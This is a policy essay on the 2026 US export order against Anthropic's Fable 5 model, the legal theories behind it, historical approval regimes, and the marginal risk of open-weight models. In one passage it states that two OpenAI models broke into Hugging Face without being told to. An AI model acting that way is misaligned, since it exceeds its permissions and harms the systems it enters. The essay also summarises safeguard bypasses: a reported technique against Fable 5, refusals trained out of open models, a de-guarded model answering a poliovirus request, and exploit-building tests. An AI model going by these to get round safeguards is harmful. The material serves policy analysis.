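*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, explained the administration's reasons. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government demonstrated a serious weakness. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether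 Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House first.

Anthropic said on June 12 that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do everything described in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

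If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order did very little to stop attackers, who could have switched to another model the same evening. That would have been a strong argument against the order under NTIA's test of marginal risk. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, and officials may have worried that the same method would unlock more. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, and the government has published no technical evidence that it did.

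Kessler told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses models for the government. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards the department had found inadequate. The safeguards could still have had a serious gap, but the experts' view makes the lack of published evidence harder to excuse.

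It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first. Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix it, while the company's June 12 statement mentions no request to do so. The House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had shared the factual basis for them. The timing would show whether the order was a last resort.

Some people suspected a political motive. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite,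 but they could have eased much of the suspicion by stating a general standard and applying it to everyone.

Anthropic has since proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the method is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure. A company shouldn't be the main author of a scale used to judge its own product, but a government agency could adopt a similar one and publish it before the next dispute.

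### Does answering a prompt export a model?

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract, the model runs in a data centre in the United States and sends the shorter contract back to her. The Commerce letter covers her only if this exchange counts as exporting the model, or at least as releasing controlled technology.

#### The authority to control the model

The letter cited two sources of authority. One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computers gave officials some factual basis for fearing this. But the section concerns a set list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied to nearly every foreigner, including Canadians. Harvard Law Review's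 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

The other was section 4817(b)(1) of the export statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members pointed out that the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had done either. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of a letter about an item the government already controls, but it doesn't show that Commerce can use a letter to add a new kind of technology to the list.

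Commerce also had to treat the model as "technology" in the legal sense. Mayer Brown notes that the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify one. The regulations mention "models" as a form technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and could not have referred to today's AI models.

#### What leaves the country

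Even if Commerce can control the model, the lawyer in Toronto receives only the text of the answer. The model's weights stay on the server and don't cross the border.

BIS had dealt with a similar question about ordinary software. In 2009 it concluded that renting out computing power over the internet isn't subject to the regulations in itself, and that the provider isn't the exporter of what customers send. In 2014 a company asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). Mayer Brown reads these opinions, together with one from 2011, as consistently holding that remote use isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, and companies had relied on them for years.

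Two people could therefore have very different legal positions under the same letter. An Anthropic engineer from France who works directly with the weights in San Francisco probably receives controlled technology, if the model is controlled. For this reason, Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. He also points out that a control on weights might prevent some of the people who could fix a safety problem from working on it.

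Showing weights to a foreign employee in the United States would not be a deemed export if weights count as object code. Deemed exports include source code but not object code, and several legal writers have compared weights with object code because nobody can read them. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by listing weights as technology rather than software, but the government wasn't enforcing that rule in June 2026.

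#### Whether an answer reveals the model

Suppose the lawyer is still a Canadian citizen but lives in Boston on a temporary visa. Nothing crosses a border, so the government must show that the model's technology was released to her. She never sees the weights, the source code or the design, so she would have to learn the technology from the model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this "a considerable stretch".

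Commerce could reply that a model's answers do gradually reveal it, since a rival can train its own model on millions of them through distillation. The essay responds that BIS has said potential access isn't a release. It adds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a release.

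The risk of distillation would also justify a much narrower order. A competing laboratory running thousands of fake accounts might learn a great deal about the model, whereas one contract from Boston reveals almost nothing about it. Commerce could have required Anthropic to stop distillation through fake accounts without restricting uses like the Boston contract.

#### Whether the answer is itself an export

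Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government, which is that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An American engineer who emailed the same information abroad might need a licence, and it isn't obvious why the rule should be different when the information comes from a model.

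This theory could cover some answers, but it can't easily justify the whole order. The shortened contract helps nobody build a controlled item, and information that is already public would fall under the exclusion for published material. The letter didn't single out dangerous answers, and most of the answers it prevented didn't exist yet. A blanket ban would make sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

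Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case more sympathetically. The argument is that export law has always covered intangible technology, that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability it is meant to govern, and that a cautious official would stop the deemed export first and settle the technical argument later. This reasonably explains why Congress might want Commerce to have such a power, but it assumes that there was a deemed export to stop, which is the most doubtful step in the argument.

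#### Other laws the government might have used

Anthropic might have argued that the exclusion for published material applied, since Fable 5 was open to the general public. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible, but it is weak for the model itself, because people could buy answers from Fable 5 without being able to obtain the weights and pass them on.

According to the essay, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, would have been an even shakier legal basis than the one Commerce used. The Treasury has already used the act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the government would not have had to show that any technology changed hands. But the act forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", and a model that writes essays on request arguably produces them.

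Under the existing rules, answering an ordinary prompt probably doesn't export a model. The order had a stronger legal basis for covering the foreign employees who handle weights than for covering the public using Fable 5, the largest group it affected.

### The bill in Congress and the lawsuit

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items subject to the export regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat it as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, because the House would have little reason to grant a power that already existed. That evidence is only suggestive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm what an agency can already do.

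The bill would not have fixed every problem with the June order. It deals with remote access to controlled items, so Commerce would still have had to show that the model was a controlled item. It would also have left open how a rule about foreign military intelligence could apply to almost every foreigner.

A court had a chance to answer these questions when Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order went beyond what either the export statute or the emergency-powers act allows, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported.

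Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the judge never ruled on.

Anthropic didn't sue over the export order. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may have been the better strategy, and the speed of the settlement supports this, since a lawsuit might have taken much longer than 18 days. The export statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge regulators. A challenger therefore has to make a harder argument, for instance that the agency acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Settling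 was sensible for Anthropic, but it left other developers without a court ruling, and the next company to receive such a letter will have the same incentive to settle.

### A precedent for withdrawing a hosted service

The June order showed that the US government can get a hosted model withdrawn after launch. It worked because Anthropic controlled access to every copy that customers used. HSF Kramer calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

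It may also help the government get developers to cooperate before a launch. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July whether officials could make the next laboratory cooperate if it didn't want to. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict a model's spread if they skipped the voluntary procedure in the June 2 executive order.

A future order might be less disruptive for Americans. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. A company with this information could cut off foreigners and keep serving everyone else. Officials might be readier to issue orders that do less damage at home.

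Mayer Brown sees a risk that officials will extend the same reasoning to other cloud products, such as tools that look for security flaws. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control stating which technical abilities concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether they were affected. Publishing the control would remove the secrecy and much of the arbitrariness, but Commerce would still need a convincing reason to call remote use an export.

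The order is a poor precedent for stopping publication. Suppose Larkfield received a similar letter the day before it planned to post Heron's weights. Posting them would make them available to foreigners, and unlike an answer from Fable 5, the file would leave the country. But if Larkfield offered the file to everyone without restriction, it could argue that the regulations did not cover Heron at all, because they exclude published material. Under the older guidance, it would not matter that the weights had been secret until then.

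The government would probably have to change the exclusion first, as it did for gun files. Commerce could do this by regulation, which officials might find easier than persuading Congress to pass a new law. The courts would then have to decide whether weights are speech and whether requiring a licence to post them is a prior restraint. The order against a hosted service did not involve either question. Until Commerce changes the exclusion, a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is more exposed to export control than one that publishes them.

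## Why rules on publication have been rare, and whether approval would break with history

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove advanced AI systems safe before release, as drug companies must for new drugs. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replied that models are information products, closer to software or publishing than to drugs, and that the United States has long refused to make people get approval before they publish.

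Requiring approval for AI models would break sharply with history if models are like books. American authors don't need permission to publish, apart from a few groups such as former national security officials, who must submit their manuscripts for review. Approval would be almost as unusual for ordinary software, but it is standard for drugs. A hosted model is also a service, and governments require licences for some services, such as banking, but not for others, such as search engines.

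A model has something in common with all of these. It produces text, costs almost nothing to copy, and does nothing until a computer runs it. Like a drug, it has to be tested because its makers can't work out everything it will do from its design. Counting precedents therefore can't settle whether approval would break with history. It helps more to look at why governments require approval for some things and whether those reasons apply to models.

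### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe*. Selling an untested drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol.

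Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. Under this rule, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, nearly reached the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, stopped it by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency had approved it.

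Mark and Scher trace the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to another disaster, the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The collision explains why the agency was created, but the approval of aircraft designs had begun 30 years earlier with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The young aviation industry had asked for federal rules because many people were afraid to fly. Today a manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate to build copies of it.

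American commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. Salvador counted two deaths between 2010 and 2024, on more than ten million flights a year. But regulators can make mistakes even with a century of experience. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia and killed 346 people, partly because the agency hadn't fully understood the software that could push the plane's nose down.

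Lawmakers don't always wait for deaths before requiring approval. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear reactors in 1946 and let private companies build them under licence in 1954, before any civilian reactor had caused a disaster. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and it must include features that prevent accidents. But Hiroshima had already shown how destructive nuclear energy could be. The 1954 law also gave companies a new freedom, whereas an approval rule for AI would take away one that developers already use.

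American courts allow approval rules for drugs and aircraft because they regulate the sale or operation of a physical thing, and such laws normally need only a rational basis. The rules don't cover descriptions of the product. A chemist can publish a drug's formula without asking the FDA, and readers who want the drug still have to make it. A file of model weights is both the description and the working product, so anyone who needs a licence to release the product also needs one to publish the description.

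#### What makes approval work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that a regulator's veto makes required testing more thorough, because a company that wants approval for its next drug has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. They then ask what allows the system to work for drugs:

- The regulator can tell exactly what the product is and who makes it.
- Scientists know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them.
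- Outsiders can see that tests are taking place.
- Unapproved products are hard to sell, partly because insurers won't pay for them.

Open-weight models fit these conditions badly. Anyone can retrain a model after its approval, so the version people use may not be the one the regulator tested. No profession controls who downloads a model the way doctors control which patients receive a drug. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, since better tests and a more settled industry could improve the fit. They also show that drug regulation falls short of its reputation. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

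Castro warns that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, which would be far too slow for AI. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Approval could be much faster for AI if it required only a few weeks of tests for a few dangers, though those tests would prove much less than the FAA demands.

### The licensing of films

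Castro overlooks film censorship in claiming that Americans have long rejected approval for speech. Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and seven states and as many as 100 other cities followed. Maryland's law, preserved by the Maryland State Archives, made it illegal to "sell, lease, lend, exhibit, or use" a film that the state's board had not approved, so it covered distribution as well as showings.

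In 1915 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require approval of films before they were shown. It held unanimously that the state constitution's protection for free speech did not cover films, which it called a business "pure and simple". The justices also thought films were more "capable of evil" because they were so attractive. In 1952, after New York banned an Italian film as sacrilegious, the Court reversed itself and held that the First Amendment protected films.

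Virginia's censorship board examined over 52,000 films between 1922 and 1968. It demanded cuts in more than 2,000, or about 4 percent, and rejected 157, of which 38 later won approval. These figures make the board look more lenient than it was, because the studios adopted their own moral code, partly to keep censors away, and left out many scenes that the boards would have cut.

The boards also strayed from their purpose. Maryland's board was supposed to approve films that were "moral and proper". In March 1917 it approved *War Brides*, a pacifist film, but banned it after the United States entered the First World War, because the film might discourage men from enlisting. A Baltimore court upheld the ban.

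Most of the boards closed after court decisions in the 1950s and 1960s. Maryland adopted the safeguards the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman* and kept its three-person board until 1981, when legislators decided it wasn't worth its $100,000 budget, according to Maryland400's *Maryland Board of Censors goes out of business* (2024).

The film boards disprove the absolute form of the historical claim. They also contradict the claim, which Howard quotes approvingly, that policymakers of the time did little to restrict the cinema. But they are an awkward precedent for people who want approval. Governments licensed a new medium because they thought it was unusually dangerous, courts agreed that it was a business rather than speech, and both judgments now look wrong. Judges will probably remember this when someone argues that weights are a tool and not speech.

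### Medical software

Software can need government permission too. American law defines a medical device partly by its intended purpose, so a program meant to diagnose disease can itself count as a device. In 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women, Congress gave the FDA the power to review devices before they are sold. Companies usually seek *clearance*, which requires showing that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Riskier devices need full approval.

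By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images (MedTech Dive). In August the agency asked the public how it should review generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA would rank a function by how far it directs or takes action, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The manufacturer would have to test the finished device, and the FDA would not evaluate the underlying model separately.

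Larkfield, the invented developer, could therefore publish Heron without asking the FDA. A company that turned Heron into a diagnostic tool would probably need clearance. Larkfield could give the FDA confidential information about Heron to help that company, but the filing would not authorise Heron for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The diabetes community has already shown how this works for published code. From about 2015, patients and their relatives posted software that adjusts an insulin pump automatically, and others installed it themselves. The FDA warned in 2019 about the risks of unauthorised systems, but the code stayed online. To offer patients a finished version, the nonprofit Tidepool applied for clearance, which it received in January 2023.

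A rule based on purpose leaves a large gap. The FDA doesn't review general chatbots, even though many people ask them for medical help. A patient who can't get an approved diagnostic tool may ask Heron instead. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that relying on chatbots for medical help is one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

The FDA is also struggling to test products that can give endless different answers. It has suggested a "competency-based assessment", modelled on doctors' exams and supervision. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's work. The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation.

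Another idea under discussion is to accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. This is sensible for a hospital product and could work for a hosted model, but it doesn't work for published weights because the developer can't see what most users do with them.

### Why governments have seldom restricted publication

#### Constitutional limits

Free-speech law explains much of the American record. Most film boards closed after courts extended the First Amendment to films. Congress also avoids passing statutes that judges seem likely to strike down, as *Debunking Antinovelty* (Litman, 2017) describes. Its example is the 2006 renewal of the Voting Rights Act, in which legislators kept an old formula with known faults because the Supreme Court had already upheld it.

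But the Constitution can't explain why other countries have behaved similarly. China censors its chatbots and still lets companies post weights without permission. Even in the United States, when the Commerce Department left published weights out of the AI Diffusion Rule, it relied on a comparison of benefits and risks, not on the Constitution. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on release policies, rightly calls First Amendment protections for code "genuine legal constraints", but exaggerates in saying that restrictions on publishing code face strict scrutiny. In *Junger* and *Corley*, appeals courts chose intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

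#### Cheap copying and foreign publishers

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous elixir, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Film censors also had physical things to track, since showing a film required heavy reels and a cinema with a fixed address. Nobody can track down every copy of a file in this way.

Easy copying makes a restriction harder to enforce, but it also makes a mistaken release harder to correct. It is therefore a better explanation for why governments might expect a rule to fail than for why they might not want one. Governments do outlaw files that are easy to copy when the harm is clear enough. Britain, for example, has proposed an offence for image generators made to produce child abuse pictures.

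Foreign publishers are a more serious obstacle. Thalidomide was on sale in dozens of countries, but Kelsey's refusal to approve it protected most Americans, because pills have to cross the border and reach patients through doctors and pharmacies. If an American agency refused to approve Heron, people could download a similar Chinese model the same day. Castro expects American companies to bear the costs of approval while attackers get the models they want from abroad.

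This explains the reluctance in 2026 well, because Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones. It is a weaker explanation for earlier decades, when the United States dominated the software industry and still let programmers publish most of their work without a licence.

#### Doubt about the harm

In 1937 a laboratory could identify the poison in a medicine, and doctors could count the deaths it caused. NTIA had no comparable evidence of harm when it advised against restricting open weights in 2024. Licensing of nuclear power began before any civilian disaster, but nobody doubted that a nuclear reaction could kill.

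The film boards are the exception, because officials licensed films for decades on thin evidence that films corrupted audiences. Doubt about harm seems to restrain governments mainly when they don't already want to control what people see.

Of these explanations, doubt about harm probably best explains the recent decisions on AI. NTIA and Commerce both weighed risks against benefits and left room to change their minds. If doubt about harm is the main reason, restrictions on publication could quickly become common once someone demonstrates a serious harm from published weights.

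#### Open research

Drug regulation leaves most research open. Scientists can publish the chemistry of a new medicine while the FDA decides whether a company may sell it. Reactors also require licenses, though a large literature on reactor physics is public. But many researchers who study AI models need the same file that an attacker would want, so a rule against publishing it restricts both.

This helps to explain why a government that readily licenses drugs would hesitate to license model weights. It is a weaker defence of unlimited publication, because developers can give selected laboratories access to weights, as OpenAI has done. But the developer then chooses its own critics and leaves out other researchers.

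#### Industry pressure

Companies have tried to prevent restrictions, most visibly in Nvidia's letter of July 2026, but industries don't always oppose approval. Aircraft manufacturers wanted federal certificates in the 1920s to reassure customers. Salvador lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported approval regulation for AI, though both companies had a lot to lose from it.

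Once an approval system exists, companies often argue about its details instead of opposing it. The FDA received hundreds of comments on generative AI, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports ranking devices by how independently they operate and how serious an error would be. It also warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Industry pressure therefore explains the content and timing of rules better than it explains why rules are absent.

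### Weights, hosted launches and products

Requiring approval to publish model weights would break with the practice of recent decades, although it would not be unprecedented. None of the ten AI measures compared earlier requires a developer to get permission before posting weights. The closest American precedents are film licensing, which has ended, and export licences for encryption, which the government has mostly abandoned.

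The claim that approval would break with history is weaker for **hosted launches**, because broadcasters have needed federal licences for about a century. The government licenses the station and may not censor its programmes. A similar system for AI would license companies instead of judging each model. But the main reason for broadcast licences was that two stations can't share a frequency, and AI has no equivalent problem. Internet companies also opened search engines, email services and social networks without government approval, so a licence for a chatbot would be new by that standard.

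American practice also changed in the summer of 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the June order against Anthropic had set a precedent that developers need permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for the wider launch of GPT-5.6 in July. These interventions were improvised, and a few weeks is too short a time to establish a tradition. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that asking permission could be right if the government handled it well, but he expected it wouldn't.

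Requiring approval for **products built on models** would not break with history. Companies have needed approval for decades to sell diagnostic programs or software that helps fly airliners, whether or not the software uses AI. Exempting such a product because it contained a language model would be unusual.

### Does unusual mean wrong?

American judges sometimes treat a law's novelty as a sign that it may be unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2012 that the lack of historical precedent can be "the most telling indication" of a severe constitutional problem. Litman considers this a poor inference in disputes over the powers of Congress, because passing a law is difficult and Congress leaves many permissible laws unpassed. Congress also could not have regulated the internet or driverless cars before they existed. *The (Ir)Relevance of Novelty as a Constitutional Criterion*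 (2013), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, also argues that novelty shouldn't count against a law, even though a long tradition can count in its favour.

Litman limits her argument to federalism and the separation of powers. She gives several reasons why individual rights may be different, including the danger that a majority will oppress an unpopular minority. A ban on publishing weights could raise individual-rights questions, so her article doesn't refute the historical objection. But that objection has to rest on what earlier generations learned, not merely on the fact that they didn't adopt such rules.

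#### Rarity as learned caution

The best case for caution is that governments repeatedly tried licensing and it went badly in similar ways. English press licensing protected a guild. Maryland's censors moved from concerns about morality to concerns about military recruitment within a year. Castro says even the narrow review of former officials' books has caused years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

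People also tend to believe that the newest medium is the exception. The justices of 1915 had a plausible reason to think films were more dangerous than books, since films could reach children and people who couldn't read, but they were mistaken about how much control this justified. A rule against advance approval is most useful when officials feel sure they have found an exception, because they are most likely to misuse the power then.

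This is a strong argument against boards that judge ideas, but a weaker one against testing whether a model can break into a power grid, because the model's success doesn't depend on anyone's morals or politics. Officials could still abuse such a test, but it would be harder to use it to suppress a pacifist film.

#### Rarity because nothing published could act

The other reading is that governments rarely restricted publication because a book can't act by itself. A reader has to understand it, decide to act and have the skill to succeed, so the police have several chances to step in and the reader has several chances to reconsider. An AI agent can plan and carry out many of those steps itself. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so without being told to. On this view, the past lack of rules for such systems isn't a tradition, just as the lack of traffic laws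 before cars wasn't one, because there was nothing yet to regulate.

The need for a human user is a much weaker safeguard with AI models than it was with books. Howard is right that a file of weights on a disk does nothing until someone connects it to a system, but connecting a capable model to the internet takes far less skill than carrying out the attack the model may then attempt.

A better objection is that publishing things that act on their own isn't new. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. The government prosecuted him under a law against computer abuse but didn't start requiring approval for software, and security researchers have openly published tools for breaking into computers ever since. Society coped because each program exploited particular flaws, which engineers could repair.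 An AI agent that can find new flaws as engineers repair old ones would weaken that defence, so the case for treating models differently depends on how well published models can do this.

Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that capable agents will create situations that no earlier test covered, and that models which keep learning may drift from the version that testers examined. The authors want governments to intervene earlier, during development. But if tests become outdated quickly, a certificate issued before release would be less useful than an aircraft's, because an aircraft's design doesn't change between flights.

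Each reading fits a different kind of danger. If officials fear what people will learn or believe from a model, the history of press and film licensing is directly relevant and should make them very reluctant to require approval. If they fear what a copy of the model can do with little human help, drug and aircraft approval are better comparisons. Biological weapons fall between the two, since the model may only give advice but the harm could be enormous. The history of licensing is still a reason for reluctance there, and a government would need much better evidence than the film censors had that a particular model makes the harm more likely.

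## Whether harm can be contained after publication, and whether a ban could be enforced

To justify stopping Larkfield from publishing Heron's weights, a government would need evidence that publication would make some serious harm more likely. It would also need a realistic way to keep Heron, or an equally capable model, from the people it is worried about.

### What one more model adds

When NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights in 2024, it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Earlier that year Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out a method for measuring marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose a regulator fears that criminals will use Heron to lock hospitals out of their own computers and demand a ransom. Under this method, the regulator would:

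1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and which parts of the attack Heron would do for them
2. estimate how much damage such attacks already do without Heron
3. list the defences that hospitals already have, such as backups
4. measure what Heron adds, for instance by comparing people who have it with people who have only search engines, ordinary hacking tools and older models
5. judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using Heron to find their own weak points
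6. state its assumptions and what it still doesn't know

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

The result depends heavily on what the regulator counts as already available. Suppose each of ten successive open models makes attacks 5 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it. Each increase is small, but together they raise the success rate by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator that compares each model only with the previous one will miss this total. Comparing every model with the tools of 2024 would reveal it, but blocking the tenth model would still prevent only the last 5 percent increase.

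### Safeguards that users can remove

A person who downloads a model's weights gets its trained refusals but none of the safeguards that a host would add. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cited in *The Open Weight Paradox*, found that people can train the refusals out in minutes.

Some open models refuse little in the first place. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, or the biology tasks with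 both good and bad uses, that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what they could get by asking. A published model's capabilities with its refusals removed matter much more than how often it refuses.

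A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering texts about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The filtered models resisted long attempts to train the knowledge back in, and they lost little general ability. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering would probably work less well against computer attacks, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned most of what it needs to attack it.

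### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who used a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed. Yoon told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The demonstration shows that the model no longer refused, but not that a beginner could have used its answer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups and had them attempt tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

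The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. At growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. If access to those models added little, publishing their weights could not have added much for novices either. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and it didn't test trained biologists, who might get more out of a model. The models it tested are also out of date. By December 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as the best closed model of that September, so the regulator deciding about Heron would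 need a new trial.

### Open models and computer attacks

Few attacks using open models are well documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have blocked its access. A month later the security firm ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran an open-weight OpenAI model. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

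So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. This is evidence about AI in general and doesn't show how much open models contributed.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because companies that host closed models can see and report misuse, but nobody sees what happens on a private copy. Controlled tests are therefore more informative for now. The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the model used the fixes to work out how to attack six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.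 Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

The test shows that an open model can do damaging work cheaply. To measure the marginal risk, a researcher would also have to find out how often human experts or jailbroken hosted models could do the same work, and at what price.

### How far open models trail closed ones

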